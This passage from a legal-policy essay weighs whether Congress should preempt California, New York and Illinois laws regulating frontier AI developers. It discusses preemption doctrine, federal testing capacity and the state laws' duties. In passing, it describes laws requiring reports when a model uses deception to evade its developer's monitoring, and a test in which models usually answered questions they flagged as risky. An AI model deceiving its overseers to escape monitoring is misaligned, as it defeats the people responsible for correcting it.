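Baker criticizes Wechsler for treating the states as a group with one shared interest. The federal government sometimes tries to gain power at the expense of all the states, but a majority of states can also use Congress to impose its preferences on the minority, which Baker calls horizontal aggrandizement. Equal votes in the Senate don't protect the minority from this. One of Baker's examples is the effort by more conservative parts of the country to write a national definition of marriage in the 1990s, when Hawaii's courts seemed about to recognize same-sex marriage.

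This criticism applies closely to frontier AI. The 2025 moratorium would have affected AI laws in most states, and the Senate rejected it almost unanimously, much as Wechsler would have predicted. But a federal ceiling limited to frontier developers would displace laws in only three states: California, New York and Illinois. Together they have six of the 100 senators and 95 of the 435 House members, well short of a majority in either chamber.

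States can't count on all of those members, either. Larry Kramer, whose argument Baker also discusses, pointed out that the devices on Wechsler's list give local interests more influence in Washington without necessarily protecting state institutions. Members of Congress answer to voters and have no duty to defend their state's legislature. For example, Jay Obernolte, who represents a California district, led the drafts that would have displaced California's frontier law.

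### Who decides which level decides

Assigning the regulation of frontier AI to the best-suited level of government requires someone with the authority to decide which level that is. If each government could decide for itself, California and the federal government would probably both claim the role.

Robert Verchick and Nina Mendelson, in *Preemption and Theories of Federalism* (2009), distinguish between deciding when federal law should override state law, which is a task for lawmakers, and determining whether it has, which is a task for judges. For interstate commerce, the Constitution gives the first task to Congress, and no state can veto its decision. Courts check that Congress has stayed within its powers and then interpret the statute.

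The division is less clear in practice. In "Preemption and Institutional Choice" (2008), Thomas Merrill, a law professor at Columbia, argued that many preemption disputes aren't about the meaning of a statute. In *Geier*, the airbag case, for example, neither the statute's preemption clause nor its savings clause made clear what should happen to the lawsuit, so the justices had to judge how much disruption to the regulators' plan was too much. Merrill thought lawyers should admit that someone is exercising discretion in such disputes and ask which institution would exercise it best.

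Congress has the strongest claim to legitimacy, and the states are represented there. But it can't foresee every state law, and its members sometimes settle for a vague clause because they can't agree on a clear one. Agencies know the technical subject and can see how state rules affect a federal program. But they also have an interest in their own authority, and the states aren't represented in them. Judges know less about the subject and have to wait for a case, but they have no program to protect and they hear from both sides. Merrill favored leaving the open questions to courts, which would use what agencies know about the facts without letting the agencies decide the outcome.

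Sharkey (2008), in *Products Liability Preemption*, gives agencies a larger role. Under Sharkey's approach, a court deciding whether federal law displaces an injured person's claim looks at what the responsible agency did when it reviewed the product. If the agency examined and weighed the specific risk at issue, the court has good reason to let that judgment stand. Sharkey puts much less trust in what agencies later say about the effect of their decisions, in legal briefs or in the introductions to new rules, because they may be inventing reasons after the fact. Sharkey contrasts this approach with a rule that would stop courts from finding preemption unless Congress had clearly called for it.

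The Supreme Court made a similar distinction a year later in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, of Vermont, lost part of an arm to gangrene after being injected with an anti-nausea drug. She sued the manufacturer for failing to warn strongly enough about giving the drug that way. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the drug's label and had announced in the introduction to a 2006 rule that federal law displaced lawsuits like Levine's. The Court gave the announcement no weight, partly because the agency had never given the states a chance to comment on it. The Court also found no sign in the agency's record that it had considered and rejected a stronger warning, and let Levine's verdict stand.

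The Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy statement on state AI laws resembles that announcement. It gives an agency's view of the effect of federal law and is not based on a federal review of a particular model. Under Sharkey's approach, a court should give it little weight. A court would have more reason to respect the view of a federal office that had tested a model for a particular danger and approved its release.

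Other scholars think that only statutes can displace state law under the Supremacy Clause. Rubenstein (2012) lists Bradford Clark and Ernest Young among them, and cites Peter Strauss for the opposite reading. Young's *Executive Preemption* (2008) starts from the fact that agencies now make far more federal law than Congress does. If the states are protected because their senators vote on federal laws, they lose that protection when an agency official writes the rule. This is a good objection to relying on Wechsler for agency rules, but under current law a valid federal regulation can displace state law just as a statute can, as the Supreme Court held in 1982.

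All these comparisons are open to the complaint that people choose the institution that will give them the result they want. Wells makes this complaint about the federal courts. The Supreme Court spent two decades making it harder for state prisoners to challenge their convictions in federal court and explained this as respect for state procedures. Wells thinks the justices' dislike of broad rights for criminal defendants very likely influenced them too. Bandes (2001), in *Erie and the History of the One True Federalism*, adds that loyalties to institutions shift with politics. Around 2000, conservatives were looking to the Supreme Court for protection and liberals were defending the primacy of legislatures. Bandes takes this as evidence that federalism has no timeless, neutral logic.

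To test whether support for a single federal AI rule is about allocation, one can ask whether the supporter would still want one if Congress were about to make it stricter than California's. In its framework, the White House asked for a standard that is both national and "minimally burdensome". Those are separate requests, and only the first concerns allocation.

### A rule about who must speak

Courts have a presumption against preemption for doubtful cases. In *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp.* (1947), the Supreme Court said it would assume that a federal statute left the states' traditional powers alone unless displacing them was the "clear and manifest purpose of Congress".

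The presumption didn't save the state law in *Rice* itself. The case concerned Illinois grain warehouses that held federal licenses. The U.S. Supreme Court found that Congress had meant the federal scheme to replace state regulation of the matters it covered, with a few stated exceptions, so warehouses with a federal license didn't need a state one.

The presumption makes more sense as a rule about which institution must take responsibility for displacing state law than as a belief that states regulate better. Frickey and Smith (2002), in *Judicial Review, the Congressional Process, and the Federalism Cases*, describe decisions in which courts consider whether the right body adopted a policy and leave the policy's merits undecided. In *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong* (1976), the Court struck down a Civil Service Commission rule that kept noncitizens out of most federal jobs. It said the same rule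 might be valid if Congress or the president adopted it, because they were responsible for immigration and foreign relations and the Commission was not. President Ford reinstated the bar by executive order within months.

A court that applies the presumption similarly declines to infer from vague words that Congress meant to override the states, and Congress can reverse the result by enacting clear language. This fits the principle of institutional settlement well, because a state statute is a duly made decision and should be displaced by a duly made change rather than by a judge's guess about what Congress wanted.

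Silence from Congress doesn't always help the states, however. Frickey and Smith's best-known example of the same technique is the doctrine that lets courts strike down state laws that interfere unduly with interstate commerce. Under that doctrine, courts assume that Congress would want the state law struck down, so the law survives only if Congress expressly allows it.

The Supreme Court has become less willing to apply the presumption. In *United States v. Locke* (2000), which concerned Washington State's safety rules for oil tankers, it refused to apply the presumption in a field with a long history of federal regulation. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), it said that judges should read an express preemption clause without any presumption either way. Lower courts have disagreed about how broadly the 2016 ruling applies. In 2018 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia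 kept the presumption for claims by people injured by medical devices, because health and safety are traditional state concerns.

For frontier AI, the 2016 decision probably matters most, since most of the proposals in Congress have used express clauses. Hung discusses the presumption as a protection for areas of traditional state authority, but it may give little protection to a state law that falls within the plain words of a federal clause. Whether the state law survives then depends mostly on how Congress worded the clause. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* notes that outcomes depend heavily on the details of each statute, but that courts have given some phrases settled meanings. For example, the Supreme Court has read "related to" in the airline statute broadly.

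The presumption could matter more if Congress passed a frontier AI law without a preemption clause and a developer then argued that the law implicitly displaced state law. The states would say that they were regulating safety, as they always have, and the developer would say that frontier AI is a matter of national security, where *Locke* suggests that the presumption does not apply.

### The argument for AI preemption

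Hart and Sacks's materials can support an argument for preempting state laws on frontier AI, but it takes four premises:

1. Frontier AI needs one national answer.
2. Federal institutions are better suited than the states to give it.
3. Federal institutions have given it by a valid procedure.
4. Their answer rules out stricter state rules.

If all four premises are true, California, New York and Illinois ought to accept that federal law has displaced their stricter rules. The argument needs both an allocation claim (1 and 2) and an acceptance claim (3 and 4). Premises 1 and 2 alone give a state reason to lobby Congress, but not to stop enforcing its law. If the argument rested only on 3 and 4, the states would have to accept even a foolish statute.

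The premise that frontier AI needs one national answer holds only if differing state laws cause some harm that developers can't avoid by meeting the strictest state's rule. Convenience isn't enough, because most companies that sell across the country would like a single rulebook, yet Congress has largely left insurance to the states since 1945, and insurers manage. A contradiction between state laws would be enough, such as one state requiring developers to publish test results that another requires them to keep secret. The effect on other states might be too, since the strictest legislature may in effect set the rule for people in forty-nine other states who didn't elect it. Anyone relying on the premise must also specify which question needs a single answer, since a national testing standard could coexist with fifty versions of negligence law.

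Anyone who claims that federal institutions are better suited has to name them, because Congress writing a statute, a Commerce Department official testing a model and a federal judge hearing a lawsuit are good at different things. The comparison also has to be fair. A proposed federal regulator, imagined with all the experts its sponsors hope for, will look better than an existing state office working within its actual budget. The claim must also specify what those institutions are supposed to be better at, since suitability depends on the aim.

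The premise about valid procedure requires a duly made decision, which for Congress means passage by both houses and presentment to the president. The houses don't have to deliberate well. Around 2000 the Supreme Court began to examine how carefully Congress had gathered facts and reasoned before passing laws that affected the states. Frickey and Smith objected that Congress can gather facts but can't produce a reasoned, collective explanation as a court can. They drew on Hans Linde, a judge and scholar who had argued in the 1970s that due process in lawmaking means following the rules for making laws. Linde's view is close to what Hart and Sacks meant by "duly". If congressional leaders added a ceiling on state AI laws to a defense bill at midnight, and both houses passed it and the president signed it, the states would have to accept it.

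Finally, the federal decision has to rule out stricter state rules, which a decision on the same subject does not always do. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a motorboat's propeller had killed a woman who fell overboard, and her husband sued the engine's maker over the lack of a propeller guard. The maker argued that the Coast Guard had settled the matter when it studied guards and decided not to require them. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because that decision was consistent with letting state law impose liability. Likewise, even if Congress followed every proper procedure in enacting the revised FRONTIER Act, the argument for displacing stricter state laws would fail, because the act would let them stand.

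## The argument that federal institutions are better suited

The fullest case for federal control of frontier AI came from two witnesses at a House hearing on 18 September 2025. Frazier (2025), a fellow in AI law at the University of Texas, said in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* that "the development of frontier AI models is a national undertaking", but that states should make rules for how people use AI within their borders. Thierer (2025), who works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* to preempt state regulation of frontier laboratories and their models.

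The White House drew much the same line in its March 2026 framework. According to National Law Review's summary, states could not regulate AI development but would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their zoning laws, and control over their own use of AI.

Neither witness argued from Hart and Sacks, but the witnesses' reasons bear on the two allocation premises: that frontier AI needs one national answer and that federal institutions are better suited to give it. How strongly those reasons support the premises depends on the regulatory task. Testing a model for dangerous abilities before release and receiving accident reports are different tasks, and a government can be good at one without being the better choice for the other.

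### Effects that cross state lines

Frazier's main argument rests on the fact that developers train one model for the whole country. A training run can last months and cost a great deal of money, so no developer can afford a separate one to satisfy each state's legislature. If California required a change to a model, people in Ohio would get it too, although they had no vote on it. Frazier compares this with the 1780s, when New York charged passing ships entrance and clearance fees, and the framers of the Constitution responded by giving Congress power over interstate commerce.

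*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) is the awkward precedent for this argument. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, and the Supreme Court let the ban stand even though farmers in other states supply almost all of California's pork. Frazier (2025), in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*, replies that farmers could raise some pigs for California and the rest as before, but developers can't divide a training run that way.

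Frazier has also drafted a bill on this basis. It would bar states for three years from setting technical standards for training, licensing developers, restricting the release of models, or imposing safety tests on model development. States could apply for waivers, and they would keep their laws on the use of AI either way. The bill's examples of barred rules don't include requirements to publish safety plans or report incidents, although its general wording might cover them.

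The argument for federal institutions is strong for any duty that requires developers to change the model. If a state made developers remove certain biology papers from their training data, users in every state would get the altered model. The argument is weak for duties that a developer can carry out without changing the model, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting an accident. Most of the duties in the three state frontier laws are of this second kind.

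Even with training rules, a state can harm its neighbors by being too lax as well as by being too strict. If a state left its developers alone and one of them released a model that helped someone make a nerve agent, the victims could live anywhere. A federal floor would address that danger, while a federal ceiling would address the delays that strict states cause elsewhere. Spillovers are therefore a reason for some federal rule, but they don't show that it should be a ceiling.

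The complaint that state AI laws burden people who can't vote in the state is also weaker against California than it looks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there, so Californians lose jobs and tax revenue when a law slows those companies down. The pork law cost California's own farmers very little, and the Court still upheld it. The complaint is stronger against New York and Illinois, which mostly regulate companies from elsewhere.

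Liability is harder to assign to one level of government. A large jury award in one state could push a developer to change its model everywhere, much as a training rule would. The White House wants to stop states from penalizing developers when a third party uses their models to break the law. But Frazier's bill would preserve general product liability law, and Thierer relies on the states' general laws to deal with harm after it happens. Advocates of federal control would therefore leave much of liability law to the states and object mainly to new liability rules aimed at developers.

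### National security and secret information

Frazier places the regulation of frontier models "squarely and exclusively" with the national government because of the threats they pose to security and economic stability. The main example is biological weapons, which AI has made easier to create, while detection has lagged behind. Thierer adds that state officials lack the classified intelligence that federal officials can consult.

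Some tasks depend heavily on secret information. To judge whether a model's answer about nerve agents is dangerous, a tester has to know which steps are difficult and which details the open literature leaves out, and governments classify much of that knowledge. Protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, also requires secret information. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a developer needs to know which foreign intelligence services are trying to steal them and how. A state government can require good security but has little of this information to give developers.

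Federal agencies have begun to use their advantage. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, created a classified assessment of how well AI models can carry out and defend against cyberattacks. If a model reaches a secret threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days' access before the model goes to a group of trusted outside partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider is in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in research centers that already do secret work for the Defense Department, which would improve the federal system without giving the states a larger part in it.

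A better objection for the states is that a subject can affect national security without becoming wholly federal. Foreign governments launch cyberattacks on American banks, yet since 2017 New York's financial regulator has required the banks and insurers it licenses to run cybersecurity programs and report serious incidents within 72 hours. State regulators also don't need security clearances to check whether an AI developer has published a safety plan or filed a report on time.

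ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* comes close to splitting the subject this way. ARI, an advocacy group that wants to preserve most state authority, accepts that cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI have "a clear national security nexus". It would allow narrow preemption of state frontier AI rules only after Congress had put a strong federal system in place.

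Frazier argues in his testimony that when Congress fails to act on a national problem, its silence does not give the states permission to act instead. Hart held almost the opposite, that state law applies by default until valid federal law changes it. The Constitution does forbid the states to do certain things whatever Congress does, such as coining money or making treaties. Regulating the safety of commercial products, however dangerous, is not among them.

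Thierer also appeals to national security in a looser sense, warning that a patchwork of state rules would hold the country back in an "AI Cold War" with China. This is an argument for light regulation at every level of government, since Congress could slow the same companies down far more than Illinois can.

### What the federal experts can do now

Thierer wants a small existing center within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, to oversee the safety and security of frontier models. The center began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

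CAISI's greatest strength is its access to models. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let the center test their models, and that the center later renegotiated those agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements in May 2026. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. According to Executive Gov, developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what the model itself can do, and some testing can take place in classified settings.

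The center can also help build tests. In October 2026 Scale AI, which makes evaluations, published a chemistry test it had developed with the center. Its 600 questions cover procedures that could be used for good or harm. The roughly 30 frontier models that Scale tested got about half the answers right, and the best got about 67 percent. When models identified a question as risky, they usually answered it anyway. Scale keeps the questions private because a test loses its value once models have trained on it. This is a practical reason to prefer a few well-guarded tests to fifty state versions, since each additional version could leak.

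The center does this work on a small budget. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in 2026, and a loan from a federal technology fund brings the total to about $15 million. According to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the $10 million is about one-eighth of the budget of the center's British counterpart. IFP, a Washington think tank, calculated what the center would need to carry out the tasks the administration's AI Action Plan gives it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports what a House committee was willing to authorize.

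| Annual amount | What it is | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Appropriation for 2026 | Roll Call |
| About $15 million | The same, plus a share of the loan | IFP |
| $20 million | House committee bill, for 2027 to 2032 | Roll Call |
| $26 million | Estimated cost of a basic version of the center | IFP |
| $27 million | White House budget request for 2027 | IFP |
| $84 million | Estimated cost of doing every assigned task | IFP |
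| $100 million | Amendment that Obernolte offered and withdrew | Roll Call |

IFP assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and nothing else. This is consistent with the available evidence on staffing, which suggests that the American center probably has a few dozen people. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as the American center, and UK AISI itself lists more than 100 technical employees.

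By most accounts, the center's staff are good at their jobs. Transformer describes their technical talent as among the strongest in Washington, but adds that neither the companies nor other federal officials have any legal duty to listen to the center. It can't demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone. No statute sets out its duties, though the House committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill that would. When the administration restricted the release of several models that month, the center had only a marginal part in the decision.

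The center's independence is also in doubt. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns's successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report in The Information, described a plan to place three of the center's senior officials under White House supervision. Former officials told the Associated Press in November that center staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political appointees will soften the findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

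The federal government's expertise could make it better suited than the states, because no state can easily combine classified knowledge, unreleased models from five leading companies and a closely guarded set of tests. But the center currently tests models only when their makers agree, and the public doesn't see its assessments. Transformer also points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety reports on their mid-2026 models list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that the American center found.

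Thierer's proposal allows for this, since it asks Congress to give the center more authority and funding. Congress can fairly consider a regulator's potential when designing it, because the same bill can supply the missing money and powers. But if Congress preempted state laws tomorrow, the public would have to rely on the center as it was then. ARI therefore sensibly requires that Congress have implemented a strong federal system, not merely enacted one.

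The argument from expertise supports federal control of testing much more than federal control of other tasks. An office that receives incident reports needs competent staff, but they don't need to know how to measure a model's skill at chemistry.

### What differing rules cost

Thierer told the House subcommittee that more than 1,000 AI-related bills were pending across the country, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. He quoted three Democratic governors who were worried about a patchwork of state rules. One of them, New York's Kathy Hochul, had said the week before that different rules in each state were not "a model for inspiring innovation"; she signed New York's frontier law three months later.

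The number of state AI bills is a poor measure of how much states regulate frontier AI, because most bills never become law and most AI bills concern something else. Thierer complains that states define terms such as "high risk" and "consequential decision" differently, but those terms come from laws on algorithmic discrimination, like Colorado's. Three state laws specifically regulate frontier developers.

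The testimony offers no measurements of the cost of complying with frontier laws. Thierer cites two essays by the policy analyst Will Rinehart, from March and early September 2025. Both appeared before any of the three states had enacted its frontier law, so they can only be forecasts. Frazier cites a study of the European Union's privacy regulation by Rebecca Janßen and colleagues. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) reports that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the regulation took effect and that the arrival of new apps fell by half. This is serious evidence that regulation can be expensive. But the regulation is a single law for the whole European Union, so the study measures the cost of a demanding rule, not the cost of having several different ones. The study also covers huge numbers of small app makers, while frontier laws apply to a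 handful of companies.

As a rough estimate, suppose that each of the three state laws required ten full-time staff, at $500,000 per person per year. Compliance would then cost $15 million a year. The FRONTIER Act's "large" developers have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, or about $333 million a year, so compliance would add at most 4.5 percent to their AI spending. For the "very large" developers, which have spent at least ten times as much, it would add at most 0.45 percent. The true figure could be lower, because work done for one state can often be reused for another. It could also be far higher if a state rule delayed a release, since a month's delay might cost a leading developer more than years of paperwork.

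The cost argument is therefore strongest for duties that can delay a model, such as a separate test or approval in each state, and much weaker for plans and reports. Thierer is right that paperwork tends to favor large companies over small ones, but few small companies can afford to train a model using 10²⁶ operations.

### Two deadlines for reporting an incident

Incident reporting is a good test of whether state rules conflict or only add to one another. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives a frontier developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours for reporting.

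Suppose a developer discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027 that someone has stolen a model's weights, and suppose both laws count the theft as an incident. New York's report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, 4 March, and California's on Tuesday, 16 March. If the thief seems about to use the model to hurt people, the developer has to alert an authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, 2 March.

Complying with both laws takes more work than complying with one, but the laws don't conflict. The developer can send the same report to both states by Thursday, or send New York a short report that day and use the rest of the 15 days to prepare a fuller one for California. If the deadlines run from different moments, the developer can meet both by counting from the earlier one. If an event counts as an incident in only one state, the developer reports it there.

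New York's shorter deadline doesn't make Californians worse off either, because it only means that officials in Albany hear about an incident twelve days sooner. A training rule in one state, by contrast, changes the model that people in the other state use. If all fifty states passed reporting laws, the paperwork would be a real nuisance, especially during an emergency. Companies already face something similar with data breaches, since every state has its own notification law and the deadlines vary.

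A less drastic measure than preemption can prevent this kind of duplication, and California has already adopted one. SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept a report made under a federal rule in place of the one SB 53 requires, if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict.

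## The argument that states are better suited

California, New York and Illinois have written frontier laws so alike that a developer can comply with all three at once. If other states copy them, the country will have something close to a single rule without an act of Congress. This weakens the premise that frontier AI needs a single federal rule. The premise that federal institutions are better suited to set that rule is harder to defend for a different reason: the states are the ones regulating frontier AI.

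### What the three laws require

All three laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how the company looks for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased model weights and the dangers of models the company uses only internally. California leaves the safety standard to each company, which chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and the state can seek a penalty if the company departs from them.

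Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, and large developers must summarize their risk assessments in it. Developers may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report serious dangers. They must report incidents that include deaths or injuries from a loss of control, and cases where a model uses deception to evade its developer's monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. They must report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury.

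The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of this. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, and lets that office write further rules. Large developers have to register with the office and pay its running costs.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an annual audit. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

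| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 (framework and audit from January 2028) |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
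| Who sues for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

These penalties apply only to large developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, confirm that only the Illinois attorney general can enforce that state's act. A $1 million penalty is only about 0.2 percent of annual revenue even for the smallest company that counts as large.

Only California's law is in force so far, so any record of enforcement has to come from there. Incident reports under that law are confidential, and the state's first anonymized summary isn't due until January 2027. Until then, the public has little basis for judging how well the law works.

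### Acting while Congress has not

An institution's competence to decide a question depends partly on its incentives, so a legislature that won't take up the question is badly placed to decide it. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he said that Congress and the president should pass something similar but had "so far been unwilling", as the Daily Herald reported. The bill had passed with support from both parties, by 110 votes to 0 in the Illinois House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to MeriTalk.

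California also took some care over its law. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024 because he thought it too burdensome for developers, then convened a group of experts. The group reported in June 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53 three months later. According to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are in California, so its legislators had good reason not to drive the industry away. The AEI study, from a think tank that usually favors light regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

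One reply is that acting first shows that a state is willing to regulate AI, not that it is good at it. Colorado postponed its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination after its own governor expressed reservations, according to *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The offices that will receive the frontier reports are also new to AI, and California's office normally deals with wildfires and earthquakes.

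This is a good answer to the claim that the states know more about AI than federal officials do. It matters less for the laws the states have passed, because none requires a state official to test a model. Officials have to read reports, notice when one is missing and decide whether to sue, which state attorneys general already do in many industries. New York and Illinois can also charge developers for the cost of administering their laws, a source of money that the federal testing center doesn't have.

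### Three laws as an experiment

Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a single state can serve as a laboratory and try a new policy without risk to the rest of the country. If nobody yet knows which rules for frontier developers work, an early national rule would commit every state to a policy that may not work.

Audits are the best current example. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 required annual audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law has no audit requirement. Illinois will start requiring audits two years earlier than California had planned, and other legislatures can then see whether enough qualified auditors exist and whether their redacted reports are worth reading.

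In other respects the three laws make a weak experiment. A good experiment applies different treatments to separate subjects and measures the results, but these treatments are nearly identical. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how closely New York's rewritten law follows California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the rewrite cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. As of September 2025, New York's bill would also have barred the release of models that posed "unreasonable" risks, but the final act doesn't. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts are also converging on published safety frameworks.

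The California and New York laws also regulate the same few companies. Developers will probably meet New York's shorter reporting deadline in both states, so nobody will find out what California's longer deadline would have achieved by itself.

Results are the hardest part to judge, since the laws aim to prevent rare disasters. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2 percent a year without a law and 1 percent with one. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe would be about 82 percent without the law and 90 percent with it. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the law had worked, even though the law had halved the annual risk.

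State laws can therefore show whether a rule is practical, but probably not whether it prevents catastrophes. A national law would have the same limitation, because catastrophes are rare. Differences between state laws also help legislators learn, but make the laws harder to comply with. The three laws differ so little that developers can easily comply with all of them, but legislators can learn little by comparing them. If New York's new office uses its power to add reporting requirements, legislators will have more to compare, but developers will have more work.

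California and Illinois don't apply the argument to their own cities. California's SB 53 displaces local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and the Illinois law reserves AI regulation to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both legislatures evidently think that uniformity is sometimes more valuable than further experimentation.

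### Injury law in state courts

State courts have decided claims about dangerous products for well over a century. If an AI agent built on a frontier model wiped a hospital's patient records, the hospital could sue the developer for negligence even if no legislator had foreseen such an accident, and a jury might have to decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

The frontier laws leave this system in place. Skadden notes that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm. New York's act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations, but it doesn't limit the remedies they already have. The published frameworks could still help an injured person in court, because they record the safeguards a company said it would use.

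In *Against Preemption*, Hills (2007) reports a standard objection that juries lack expertise. Jurors would have to rely on competing paid experts to decide whether another month of testing would have caught a flaw. Catastrophes raise a worse problem, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer worth $20 billion caused $200 billion of damage, its victims could recover at most a tenth of their losses, so the prospect of being sued would give the developer much too little reason to be careful. Injury law therefore works better for ordinary accidents than for the disasters that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent.

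State courts' long experience is a good reason to leave general liability law with the states, which Frazier and Thierer would largely do anyway. But that experience does little to justify letting states write special duties for frontier developers.

### State laws as a prompt to Congress

Roderick Hills, a law professor, argues that state laws can force Congress to take up questions it has been avoiding, whether or not the laws are any good. Members of Congress represent a large and varied public, so they tend to avoid divisive questions, leave them to agencies and concentrate on services for their constituents. When state politicians regulate an industry, the industry asks Congress to preempt the state law, and Congress then has to address the question.

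Hills thinks business groups should bear the burden of going to Congress because they have more consistent reasons to seek preemption than their opponents have to resist it. If courts refused to find preemption in vague federal statutes, businesses would have to seek a new law from Congress instead of winning in court. Their opponents tend to rely more on publicity than on committee procedure, so the dispute would take place in public.

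California, for example, set the first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s, and carmakers told everyone else that California was a special case. After New York and Pennsylvania began to consider their own rules, the carmakers asked for a national standard. As Fu and Phillips-Robins recount, Congress authorized federal rules in 1965 and overrode state rules in 1967, though it let California apply for waivers.

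Frontier AI has followed a similar course so far. Congress moved from the 2025 moratorium to the three regulatory bills of December 2026 after three states had passed laws. The state laws may have helped cause this change, but growing alarm about the models could also explain it.

State action doesn't always lead to a stronger federal law. In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a federal law that barred such state laws and replaced them with a far weaker standard. Businesses and their allies also don't always have to fight in public. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) describes a last-minute attempt in November 2025 to add AI preemption to the annual defense bill while the proposed text was still secret.

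Under Hills's argument, the states also have a limited role, since they are good at starting a national decision but Congress is left to finish it. Someone who accepts the argument can oppose preemption by a court or an agency and still think Congress should decide.

### Rules for people who can't vote on them

Thierer told the House subcommittee that Sacramento and Albany "should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation." Supporters of the state laws have supplied some evidence that this is happening. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026), so a developer can't sensibly avoid them. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three laws have in effect created a national compliance standard, though only about a fifth of Americans live in those states.

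Fu and Phillips-Robins suggest three conditions for Congress to override an outlier state: its rule must be unusual, be flawed in substance, and have a real prospect of becoming the national standard. In September 2025 they thought no state was close to setting national policy for AI as a whole. The last condition now seems to hold for frontier developers. The first two are harder to establish, since three states have adopted much the same rule and the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The Illinois audit requirement comes closest to meeting all three, because only Illinois has imposed it and its effects will be national. But the companies in the White House accord have also agreed to hire outside auditors.

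The complaint about votes is a strong reason for Congress to be able to override state laws, a power it already has, since Congress is the only legislature that everyone affected helps to elect. It is a weaker reason for states to wait until Congress uses that power, because people in Illinois are exposed to the risks of models built in California and have no vote there either.

### What the Constitution stops states from doing

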